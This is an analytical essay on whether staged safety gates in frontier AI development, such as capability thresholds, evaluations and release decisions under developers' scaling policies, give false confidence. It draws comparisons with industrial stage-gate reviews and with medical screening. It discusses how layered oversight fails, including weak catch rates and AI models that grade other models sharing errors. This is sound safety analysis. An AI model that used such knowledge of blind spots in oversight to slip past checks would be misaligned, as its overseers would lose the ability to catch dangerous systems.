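# Do Staged Safety Gates in Frontier AI Scaling Produce False Confidence?

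## What a stage gate is and how AI developers came to use one

A stage gate is a review between two stages of a project at which named people decide whether the project continues, goes back for more work or stops. Oil, mining and chemical companies put large investments through a series of these reviews so that they commit most of the money only after studying what they are buying. Since 2023, several AI companies have adopted a similar arrangement for their most capable models. They test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise to have certain protections in place before they release the model or, in some cases, develop it further. Passing a gate reassures people inside and outside the company, but how much it should reassure them depends on what happened in the review, which outsiders seldom see.

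### The stages of an industrial project

IPA's *Capital Projects*, a 2016 book from a consultancy that studies large industrial investments, has the example of a company whose laboratory is finishing a new product and which now needs a factory to make it. The process begins when the company assigns someone to look into ways of producing the stuff, and ends when the factory is in service. Companies differ little in how they divide up the time between. The Project Production Institute's *Stage Gate* (2021), a critical account by a body that would like to see projects run more like production lines, sets out five stages:

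1. Identify the opportunity. The company works out what it needs and why. At the gate, the gatekeeper (the person or board with authority to decide) settles whether the idea merits money for further study.
2. Choose a concept. Staff compare the alternatives, for instance one large plant or two small ones, a new site or an extension of an old one. The gatekeeper picks the concept to take forward, or ends the project here.
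3. Define it. Engineers and planners work up the chosen concept until they can give a dependable estimate of cost, schedule and return. This stage closes with the final investment decision, the gate at which the owner commits the money to build.
4. Build. Contractors complete the engineering, buy the equipment, construct the plant and test it. The question at the gate is whether the plant is fit for the operating organisation to take over.
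5. Operate. The plant may run for decades, but as a project stage this covers only the handover and the operators' acceptance of what they have received.

Project managers call the planning and engineering in the first three stages front-end loading. This work costs little compared with construction, so an owner who stops at the second gate loses some salaries and consultants' fees, while one who stops halfway through construction loses far more. The Project Production Institute says that gates "meter" spending. They therefore provide most of their protection at or before the final investment decision. By the fourth gate the money has been spent, and a refusal can only send the contractors back to fix things.

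A gate needs a deliverable and a criterion for judging it. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a short guide from a British innovation network, gives an example from product development in which the project team must deliver a forecast of market growth, and the forecast must be at least 6% a year. The gatekeeper can then approve the project for more investment, send it back for more work, or kill it. In a large company, several executives share this job, and IPA describes a governance structure that gives each of them a set role so that they check one another. IPA judges how well they chose by comparing the net present value that finished projects achieved (expected future cash flows, discounted to today, less the project's cost) with the value the owner expected when it approved the funds.

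### From NASA to the chemical industry

Builders of large mechanical and chemical plants worked in something like stages in the 1940s. NASA introduced the formal review at the end of each stage in the 1960s. In February 1964 its Ranger 6 probe crashed into the Moon without sending back any pictures, and members of Congress told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that they would tolerate no more failures. Webb wanted more control over new projects, and phased project planning was one of the tools he chose. *On Mars*, NASA's official history of its early Mars programme, dates the scheme from July 1964, when Webb's associate administrator Robert Seamans advised that new projects should go through advanced studies, definition and prototype design before anyone built flight hardware. Official guidelines followed in October 1965.

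One of the first projects to use phased planning was Voyager, a plan to land on Mars that was unrelated to the later probes of the same name. NASA approved it in December 1964 and hired three companies for 90-day design studies. During those studies, the Mariner 4 spacecraft flew past Mars and found the atmosphere so thin that every proposed landing capsule was useless. Managers postponed the next phase to think, which was surely the right engineering decision. But a large project survives partly on momentum, the spending, promises and competitive pressure that make it harder to stop as it advances, and the delay took that momentum away from Voyager. In December 1965 NASA gave up the 1971 flight, after receiving $10 million in the coming year's budget instead of the $150 million it had hoped for. *On Mars* says that decision doomed the project, and describes phased planning as double-edged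 because clear decision points make it easier to redirect a project but also easier to end it. Voyager ended mainly because it lacked money, though the phases provided convenient points at which to stop it.

NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) said the phases were meant to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit, and warned readers against treating the listed work as a checklist.

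The name and the popular form of the method come from Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor. In Sopheon's *Stage-Gate*, an interview on a software vendor's website, Cooper recalls watching teams at DuPont, United Technologies and other firms take bold new products to market, then building a process from what the successful teams did. He sent the results to a few people before publication. A senior executive at Exxon replied "Right on! Let's do it", and Exxon became one of the first major users, soon followed by DuPont. Cooper's book *Winning at New Products* appeared in 1986. His firm, Stage-Gate, still defines a gate as a point where senior leaders decide both whether a project continues and what resources it gets.

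Cooper designed his method for new products. By the end of the 1980s, Exxon Chemical and DuPont had applied it to capital projects, meaning plants and other large physical assets, because they wanted to make the investment decision before they had spent much money. The Project Production Institute complains that they left out the flexibility in Cooper's method and kept the bureaucracy. That seems a little unfair, because the flexible version was still a proposal in 1994. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper (1994) called NASA's process the first generation and the stage-gate systems then in use the second, and found the second too slow and bureaucratic as well. By 2016, three-quarters of IPA's clients had a version of the method that the consultancy considered serviceable.

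### How AI developers built their own

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first AI policy of this kind in September 2023. Unlike an oil company, it wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet and might arrive quickly. Looking back at the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had responded with a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter protections. Anthropic hoped that this would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for training or launching a model, and that rivals would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

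"Scaling policy" is a convenient name for an AI developer's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Developers give these documents different titles, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers amend these documents, Zhu (2026) finds the same basic parts in each: thresholds, evaluations and consequences.

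The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testers then run capability evaluations to find out whether a model has that ability. These range from written questions, on which the model is compared with experts, to trials that measure how much better novices do with the model's help. The testers should try to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test will make it look safer than it is.

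If the tests show that the model falls below the threshold, the developer has a rule-out, and the model goes ahead under its existing protections. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said such findings were getting harder to make with confidence. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer must have the matching safeguards ready. Some safeguards limit misuse, such as classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Others guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Anthropic switched on a stricter set of both kinds for some models in May 2025. It says it also applied the safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

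The last part of a gate is the decision, and policies differ in how early it applies. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a strict gate on paper, publicly committing the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

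Twelve developers have published a scaling policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Several companies that promised a policy around the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, were missing from METR's index of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in late 2025.

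Not all twelve policies set up a gate. In METR's survey, nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The survey was done before Anthropic rewrote its policy. A policy with no threshold, or no stated point at which work stops, may still usefully describe a company's safety practices, but it gives a gatekeeper little to enforce.

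### Whose loss the gate prevents

| | Project gate | AI gate |
|---|---|---|
| What it guards | The owner's money | The public, against catastrophic harm |
| Who decides | The owner's senior executives | The developer's own leadership, sometimes with its board |
| What a stop costs | Before the final investment decision, the price of studies and engineering | Work already put into a model, delayed revenue, ground lost to rivals |
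| Who bears the harm if a bad project or model passes | Mostly the owner and its investors | Mostly people outside the company |

The last row matters most. An owner that approves a bad mine loses its own money, so it has a selfish reason to review the project honestly. (Refineries and mines can also kill people, but the industry has separate safety sign-offs for that.) An AI developer that approves a dangerous model collects the revenue, while most of the possible victims have never dealt with the company. Anthropic accepts this framing when it writes that its policy weighs benefits and costs "from the perspective of the world at large". A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, through lawsuits and regulation, and because its staff live in the same world. But its private loss would be a small part of the total, and the people who would bear the rest have no say in the decision.

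The consequences of stopping also differ. A project owner can make its main decision before building anything. An AI developer can't fully test a model it hasn't trained, so its release gate comes after much of the spending, when competitors may be about to launch. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. That argument suits a company that wants to keep going, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, judge the underlying problem to be real.

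On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). By then, Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause but kept the freedom to do so. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders can halt a release, but much weaker evidence that a written gate would make them do so.

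In practice, who decides is less clear than the table's entry for AI suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the leading companies, found that their policies sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds or independent audits.

### Two ways for a gate to mislead

A ratifying gate records a decision that earlier commitments have already settled. The Project Production Institute describes industrial projects in which the company buys equipment with long delivery times, or starts on the infrastructure, before the final investment decision, so the executives often have nothing left to decide when they meet. The same could happen in AI if a company has already promised its customers a launch date for a model. The review and sign-off would still take place, but no finding the reviewers were likely to make would change the outcome.

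False confidence is how much more people believe in a system's safety after it passes a gate than the gate's ability to catch problems justifies. It varies from person to person. An engineer who watched the tests may have none, while a board member who saw one slide, or a customer who read the word "passed" in an announcement, may have plenty. Ratification creates no false confidence if everyone knows the gate is a formality, because nobody is reassured by it. An honest and powerful gatekeeper can still create a lot of false confidence by relying on a test that misses the danger or a threshold set in the wrong place.

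The question about staged gates in AI has two parts. The first is how reliably these gates, as developers run them, catch a dangerous model and hold it back. The second is whether the people who rely on a pass have more confidence in it than that reliability justifies.

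## How much a passed gate should change your mind

Both parts of that question turn on one number, the share of dangerous models that a gate actually stops. Call this the catch rate. A dangerous model can get through because the tests miss the danger, or because the tests find it and managers go ahead anyway. The catch rate c is therefore the chance d that the gate detects a dangerous model, multiplied by the chance s that a detection leads to a stop:

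c = d × s

Let p be the share of models arriving at the gate that are unacceptably dangerous. If safe models always pass, then among the models that pass, the dangerous share is:

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

### A worked example

Nobody knows these values for any AI developer, so the inputs here are illustrative. If p is 10%, d is 60% and s is 50%, the catch rate is 30%. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The tests flag 60 of them, and managers stop 30 of those. The other 70 dangerous models are released along with the 900 safe ones, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7.2% (70 in 970).

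Suppose an observer has read only the announcement and assumes that the gate catches 95% of dangerous models. She expects five dangerous models to pass along with the 900 safe ones, so she puts the chance that a passed model is dangerous at about 0.6%. The true chance is thirteen times her estimate. Her false confidence is the difference between the two, a little under seven percentage points.

The formula can also help someone decide what to fix. The danger after a pass falls to 5.3% with a perfect test and the same managers, and to 4.3% with the same test and managers who act on every detection. An extra point of reliability reduces the danger more when it is added to the weaker of d and s. Published test results provide evidence only about d, and outsiders can easily forget s, which depends on how much momentum the project has when the result comes in.

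A screening programme can be ineffective even when its test is sensitive. In a model of Covid screening, *SARS-CoV-2 screening* (Skittrall, 2021) estimated that daily testing with a sensitive test would prevent 70% of onward transmission if everyone attended and everyone who tested positive isolated at once. Weekly testing with a sensitive test would prevent 7% if there were courier delays, missed appointments and people who didn't isolate.

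Someone who thinks 10% is the wrong starting point can choose another figure, convert it to odds of danger, and multiply those odds by 1 − c. With c at 0.3, odds of 1 to 9 become 0.7 to 9. If the gate only ratifies decisions already made, c is zero and the odds don't change.

The assumption that safe models always pass also matters. A gate that stopped 30% of all models at random would have the same 30% catch rate, but a model that passed would still have a 10% chance of being dangerous. A long list of stopped models is therefore weak evidence that a gate works, unless someone can show that it stopped the dangerous ones.

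When danger is rare, most of what passes a test will be safe even if the test is poor. *Sense and sensitivity* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2021) discusses a rapid Covid test that health officials tried out on people without symptoms in Liverpool. Only 45 of the 3,026 participants had the virus, so a person who skipped the test was already about 98.5% likely to be uninfected. The test detected only 48.89% of infections, yet 99.23% of the people who tested negative were uninfected. Similarly, a developer whose released models have all proved harmless may have a good gate, or may not yet have built anything dangerous.

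### When a gate does more harm than good

Even a weak gate reduces harm if nothing else changes. But people may take fewer precautions after a model passes. A developer might assign fewer staff to watch for misuse, or a customer might connect the model to systems it would otherwise have kept separate. Each dangerous model that gets through then does more damage than it would have without the gate.

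In the example, 70 dangerous models get out instead of 100. If the harm from each one rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43%, total harm is unchanged, and any larger rise means the gate has made things worse. In general, a gate that stops a fraction c of dangerous models breaks even when the harm from each remaining one rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c).

| Catch rate | Danger after a pass, starting from 10% | Harm per dangerous release at which the gate stops helping |
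|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Any increase |
| 30% | 7.2% | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 4.3% | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 0.6% | 20 times |

The more dangerous models a gate catches, the more complacency it can offset. But people decide how much to relax based on how good they think the gate is. The observer who believes in a 95% catch rate could accept a change that doubles the harm from each dangerous release and still expect total harm to fall by 90%. At the true catch rate of 30%, total harm would rise by 40%.

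Kacelnik and Kacelnik (2021), in *Behavioral risk compensation and the efficacy of nonpharmacological interventions*, separate the "raw" effect of a measure, with behaviour held fixed, from the "net" effect once people have adjusted. The loss from adjusting is greatest when the abandoned precaution gave the most protection. The paper's invented example about face masks happens to use the same 30%. Someone who normally stands 1.5 metres from others puts on a mask that cuts transmission by 30%, feels safer, and halves the distance. The risk of infection more than doubles. For someone who already stood at 0.75 metres, the same mask and the same halving reduce the risk by about 20%, because that person was giving up very little protection.

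Relaxing other precautions can also make a failing programme look better if it is judged by what it catches. In Skittrall's realistic scenario, screening cuts transmission by 6.7% if people with minor symptoms keep isolating as before. If they all stop isolating because screening reassures them, transmission ends up 13.7% higher than with no screening. Yet the share of transmissions that screening intercepts rises slightly, to 7.3%, because there are more infectious people in circulation for it to catch.

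### Do people relax after a safety measure?

These models show what relaxation would do, but not how common it is. Researchers call such relaxation risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous by arguing in 1975 that American car-safety standards had saved no lives overall because drivers in safer cars drove more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept from HIV research, says others have since shown his results to be wrong.

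Seat belts are a good test of the effect, because if belted drivers took more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, used American data from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%, and their main estimates found no clear change in deaths among people outside the vehicles. However, when they weighted states by population, three of four estimates linked upgrading from a weaker law to more deaths outside vehicles. Overall, the belts saved lives, and most of that benefit remained after accounting for any riskier driving.

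The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 gave no support to risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from one laboratory. In one of them, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told volunteers that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer task, although a helmet could not have protected them from anything in it. In the other, Walker rode a bicycle and found that drivers left him less room when he wore a helmet. A later reanalysis found that the effect disappeared when passes were sorted by whether drivers left at least a metre. The study is still a useful reminder that protection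 could make people other than the wearer less careful.

*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), published in the BMJ, argues most forcefully against the theory and says it should be abandoned. In six randomised trials of face masks, people given masks did not wash their hands less, and in two of the trials they reported washing them more. The article also cites pooled trials of drugs that prevent HIV, whose users might be expected to take more sexual risks. Bacterial sexually transmitted infections were 1.14 times as common among people offered the drugs (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.34), so the data are consistent with anything from a 3% fall to a 34% rise. Some of these trials are a weak test because they compared the drug with a placebo, and people on a placebo may feel just as protected.

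However, a larger review of 47 papers, *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024), found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in 5 of 6 field experiments they kept as much distance or more.

A helmet or a belt is a poor stand-in for a gate in one respect. It protects its wearer whatever the wearer believes, whereas a pass is a piece of information, and people are supposed to act on it. Medical tests are closer. Here the evidence is thinner but leans somewhat more towards relaxation:

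- Jones Ritten and colleagues, whose survey Millest and colleagues cite, found that students at two American universities who took more Covid tests also went to more risky events, and that the students who most believed testing protected them went to the most. (Perhaps sociable students simply needed more tests.) A randomised trial of antibody testing by Ludema and colleagues found no significant change in behaviour.
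- At hospitals that tested every patient on admission, some staff left off their eye protection when a patient had tested negative, although the rules required it with everyone. This comes from *Routine surveillance of asymptomatic healthcare personnel*, whose authors were reporting what they had noticed at their own institutions and had not run a study.
- Patients who developed bowel cancer after a negative screening test told interviewers that they had taken the result as "an all clear" or thought they had "passed", according to *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*. Some remembered, on reflection, that the leaflet had told them to watch for symptoms. In *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, focus groups thought that a negative result might delay a visit to the doctor for a while, but not if the symptoms persisted.

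None of this supports a general rule that people cancel out their own safety measures. A 43% increase in harm would be large by the standards of this research, and it would be a mistake to assume one. But the studies mostly measure spontaneous changes in individual behaviour, whereas a developer that goes without the stronger safeguards after a rule-out is following its own policy. If the rule-out is wrong, that policy leaves the protection missing even if nobody has become less careful.

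Pugh and colleagues sensibly suggest using positive results from a test that misses a lot to impose restrictions, but not using negative results to lift them. An AI developer could likewise add safeguards when a weak gate finds a problem, and keep the existing ones when a model passes. Pugh and colleagues admit that this rule is hard to communicate, and it would be even harder for a company that had spent months preparing for a launch.

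### Three gates with one blind spot

Adding more gates makes up for a weak one only if the new gates catch dangerous models that the first one misses. Consider three gates that would each catch 30% of dangerous models on its own. If they fail independently, 34% of dangerous models get through all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If they all miss the same models, 70% get through, the same as with one gate. In that case the second and third reviews catch nothing more, but they add paperwork and probably make people more confident.

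Real gates will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all dangerous models are dangerous in a way that none of the three gates can detect, and that each gate independently catches 60% of the rest. Each gate still catches 30% of dangerous models, but 53% now get through all three, and adding more gates of the same kind can't bring that below 50%. This could easily happen if a safety team, an executive committee and a board all rely on the same capability evaluation. It could also happen through s, if all three groups face the same launch date.

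Correlation between failures matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They also compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failures. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how strongly the failures are correlated.

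Software engineers ran into the problem decades ago. One way to make a critical program reliable is to have several teams write versions of it separately and take a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that this relies on separately written programs failing independently. In their experiment, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable alone, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

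AI models that check other AI models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do this more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same concern about software that AI writes, defends and tests, where a flaw that the models all miss can pass every stage. A developer that has one model grade another's test results should count the two as rather less than two independent opinions.

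### What a clean record is worth

Gatekeepers often have to judge a system from tests that found no failures. The rule of three gives a quick estimate. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a system with failure rate q passes all n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate above 1% is hard to believe, but a rate of 0.5% is still possible.

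For a developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the bound is 3/20, or 15% per release (the exact figure is 13.9%). Even if every dangerous model caused a catastrophe, a developer using the weak gate in the worked example would have 20 harmless releases in a row about 22% of the time, so this record is not enough to tell the weak gate from a much better one.

One could also test the gate by sending it models already known to be dangerous, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. To support the observer's 95% catch rate, the gate would have to stop about 60 of them without a miss. Most developers would struggle to assemble that many.

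Individual test questions are easier to get, but the rule applies only to trials that are independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 attempts to extract dangerous help all fail, the bound appears to be 0.1%. But if those attempts are small variations on 30 ideas, the effective number of trials may be nearer 30, and the bound nearer 10%. The bound also doesn't cover ideas outside those 30, which a determined attacker will look for.

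Reliability engineers have long worked on these difficulties. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's 1993 point that demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an infeasible amount of testing. It describes a partial answer called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they are prepared to defend, such as 80% confidence that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a certain situation. The calculation then uses whichever starting beliefs fit that statement and give the least favourable result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

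The method is cautious and requires a lot of evidence. In one example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), where one of the input bounds was one in ten thousand, the software needed between about 47,000 and 52,000 demands without a failure, depending on the other assumptions. The paper also cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after fixing a fault found in testing, it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the old results and start counting again. A developer that patches a model and reruns the test until it passes is being much less conservative than this.

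Most gate decisions rest on an argument as well as on counts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to part of an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so the method multiplied the confidence in each. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader needed 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence falls to 70%, so a board could find every component convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

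Barrett and colleagues assumed that the seven doubts were independent, and they note that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than one chain. They found it hard to put credible numbers on the components. They propose, among other things, replacing the panel of human experts who estimate the probabilities with a panel of language models, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them should probably count for less than agreement among human experts.

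## Did stage gates improve oil, mining and chemical projects?

AI gates have a short record, but industrial companies have used stage gates for decades. Comparing the results owners expected when they approved funding with the results they got shows how far they should have trusted a passed gate. It is harder to tell whether the gates changed those results.

### Projects that follow the process

IPA grouped projects by how many requirements of the stage-gate process they had met, and compared each group's net present value with the forecast. Projects that met every requirement delivered about 5% more than forecast. Projects that met some of the requirements fell 22% short, and those that met none fell 45% short. Projects that followed the process were also much less likely to run late, go over budget, work badly, or make something that too few people wanted.

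A small error in cost can cause a large shortfall in net present value. Suppose a plant is expected to cost $1,000 million and its future cash flows are worth $1,200 million today, so its net present value is $200 million. If the plant costs 4.4% more than planned, the owner loses $44 million, or 22% of that value. A 22% shortfall can therefore occur without anything going dramatically wrong on site.

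The average project also loses 22%, according to JPT's *Ten Things to Know About the Stage-Gate Process for Projects*, an article by Paul Barshop, a director at IPA. This matches the figure for projects that met some requirements, probably because most projects are in that group. IPA says that they "sort of muddle through". Barshop adds that only 60% of projects meet all their business objectives. If those projects delivered exactly what their owners forecast, the other 40% must have lost 55% on average to bring the overall loss to 22%.

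### Projects that cost more than a billion dollars

Very large projects do worse. Edward Merrow has studied them for more than 30 years, at the research organisation RAND and then at IPA. In *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects*, he defined megaprojects as those costing more than $1 billion in 2003 prices, and judged them against what their owners had promised at the final investment decision. Only 22% of oil and gas megaprojects succeeded, compared with about half of those in other process industries, such as minerals and chemicals.

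On average, the failed oil and gas projects cost 33% more than planned after inflation and fell 30% behind schedule, and 64% of them had serious and lasting production problems in their first two years. In 2003 Merrow had found that about half of the industry's megaprojects succeeded, and that projects of $300 million to $600 million mostly went well. He attributes the sharp fall in the success rate since then to poor cooperation between the functions in oil companies' project organisations, which left large projects more exposed to weak preparation, rushed schedules and changes of leadership.

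A success rate of 22% is compatible with IPA's 60%, because the projects and the tests of success differ. Barshop drew on IPA's records of more than 17,000 downstream projects, such as refineries and chemical plants, most of which are presumably much smaller than a new offshore oilfield. James Porter, a retired chief engineer of DuPont, asks in the foreword to Merrow's *Industrial Megaprojects* (2011) whether a project will exceed its budget or schedule by more than 25%. A project 20% over budget could pass that test and still miss one of its owner's objectives. Porter says 65% of more than 300 megaprojects failed, which is about what one would expect from a sample with slightly more oil and gas projects than others.

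All of these megaprojects had passed their final investment decision, so the formula for the catch rate applies to them. If the gate stopped half of the oil and gas projects that were going to fail, and 78% of the approved projects still failed, then about 88% of the projects submitted for approval were heading for failure. Such a high share would be extraordinary. It is more likely that the gates stopped well under half of the failing projects, or that many projects were sound at approval and went wrong during construction. Either way, an investor who took approval as a sign that an oil megaproject would succeed was usually wrong.

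Merrow thinks many of the projects reached the gate badly prepared. He writes that companies routinely define megaprojects less thoroughly than smaller projects before authorising them, although thorough definition costs only 3% to 5% of the eventual capital cost. On a project of a few billion dollars, that might be $100 million. If the company then cancels the project, it must deduct the whole amount from its earnings at once, and senior managers are reluctant to take that risk.

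### Good gates or good owners?

IPA concludes that the process works when companies use it correctly. It points out that projects that met all, some or none of the requirements faced the same market and external risk on average, so the successful ones weren't simply easier. But differences between the companies could also explain the results. A company with capable engineers, patient executives and departments that talk to each other will probably meet its gate requirements, and it would probably build good plants without the gates.

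This kind of selection could produce a large gap on its own. Suppose half of all projects have well-run owners and always deliver their forecast value, while the other half have badly run owners and always lose 45% of it, whether or not they follow the process. If well-run owners follow it on 80% of their projects and badly run owners on 20%, the projects that followed it will lose 9% on average and the others will lose 36%. That gap of 27 percentage points is more than half of the 50 points that separate IPA's best and worst groups.

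Merrow's experience strengthens this worry. The chief executive of a large company once asked him why the company couldn't follow such straightforward advice about projects, and Merrow replied that it was incapable of the deep cooperation the work required. He also writes that schedule pressure dooms more megaprojects than any other single factor. A company in a hurry, or one whose departments don't cooperate, is likely both to skip gate requirements and to build badly. Making it complete the missing documents would not give it more time or make its departments cooperate.

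The way IPA measures value creates further problems, which don't all point in the same direction:

- An owner can beat its forecast by forecasting less. If thorough preparation mainly makes owners more realistic, the ratio of actual to expected value will improve even when the plant itself is no better.
- The comparison covers projects that owners funded. A gate that kills a hopeless mine at the concept stage may save its owner a fortune, but no completed project will show the saving.
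- IPA sells project evaluations and holds its project data privately, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison with the quality of the owner held fixed.

IPA benchmarks projects before the final investment decision. If its comparison uses those early assessments, its analysts rated each project's preparation before they knew how the project would turn out, so a later failure could not have lowered the rating.

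Academic research has done less to settle the question than one might expect. *Front-End Loading in the Oil and Gas Industry* (van der Weijde, 2008), a master's thesis written partly at Shell, compared how completed projects had been prepared with five measures of their success: cost predictability, schedule predictability, cost relative to the industry, speed relative to the industry, and an overall score that also included safety. IPA's indexes of front-end loading and team development, and major late design changes, were each correlated with at least two of these measures. Ten other features of the early work were correlated with only one measure each, and some that seemed to help on one measure had no effect or a negative effect on another. With so many comparisons, chance alone could have produced a few of these correlations.

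The thesis therefore gives some support to IPA's index, though better teams may simply have scored higher and done better. Van der Weijde noted that front-end loading costs 1% to 7% of a project's total spending, and that no scientific work had yet shown that it saves more than it costs. More than a decade later, *The Front End of Projects* (Williams, Vo and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 524 papers and still found the literature on the early stages of projects fairly sparse.

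In *Project Managers' Front-End Decision Making*, Lawani, Flin and colleagues (2021) also call front-end loading under-researched. They cite an analysis of 200 oil and gas projects that found an average cost overrun of 18%, with larger overruns on larger projects. They also cite a survey of 78 staff who worked on oil and gas developments. About 90% thought major decisions should use formal decision analysis, but only half thought those decisions did.

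### The case for abandoning gates

The Project Production Institute concludes that stage gates are not working in these industries. It argues that after four decades of stage gates, the performance of capital projects is still "largely unpredictable" and overruns cost owners billions of dollars every year. It blames the gates for some of this, because teams concentrate on passing the next review and persuade themselves that their work is more mature than it is. Companies also put off important choices, such as who will supply the equipment, until after the final investment decision, so the cost can still change after that decision.

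Its most distinctive argument is that gates add delay. Under Little's law, which comes from the study of production systems, the average time a piece of work takes to get through a system equals the amount of work in progress divided by the rate at which work is finished. If engineers have 60 design packages in progress and complete 10 a month, a package takes six months. If a gate makes finished packages wait until the number in progress reaches 90, and the rate stays the same, a package takes nine months. IPA's comparison would miss most of this delay because it starts from the forecast at the final investment decision, which already includes any time the owner lost before then.

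The institute's evidence for its broader conclusion is weaker. Poor average results don't show that gates fail, because IPA's data suggest that most projects meet only some of the requirements. The institute would need to compare gated projects with similar projects that had no gates, and it doesn't. It even concedes that stage gates tamed the chaos that came before them. It promotes an alternative, Continuous Flow, in which milestones are suited to each project's work, but offers no results from projects that have used it. Continuous Flow still includes a point at which the owner decides whether to invest, so the disagreement is partly about where to put the gates.

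### Norway's compulsory reviews

Norway provides a better test in one respect, because large public projects there can't opt out of review. The Concept Research Programme, a university group that studies the review system, says in *Background and history* that the government began examining its methods in 1997 after numerous public projects had run late, gone over budget or turned out badly. The government reviewed 11 of them and introduced outside checks in 2000. Outside advisers now check each large project twice. They examine the choice of concept before the cabinet lets detailed planning begin, and the cost estimate and management plans before parliament provides the money. According to the programme, the Ministry of Finance draws the advisers from seven consortia.

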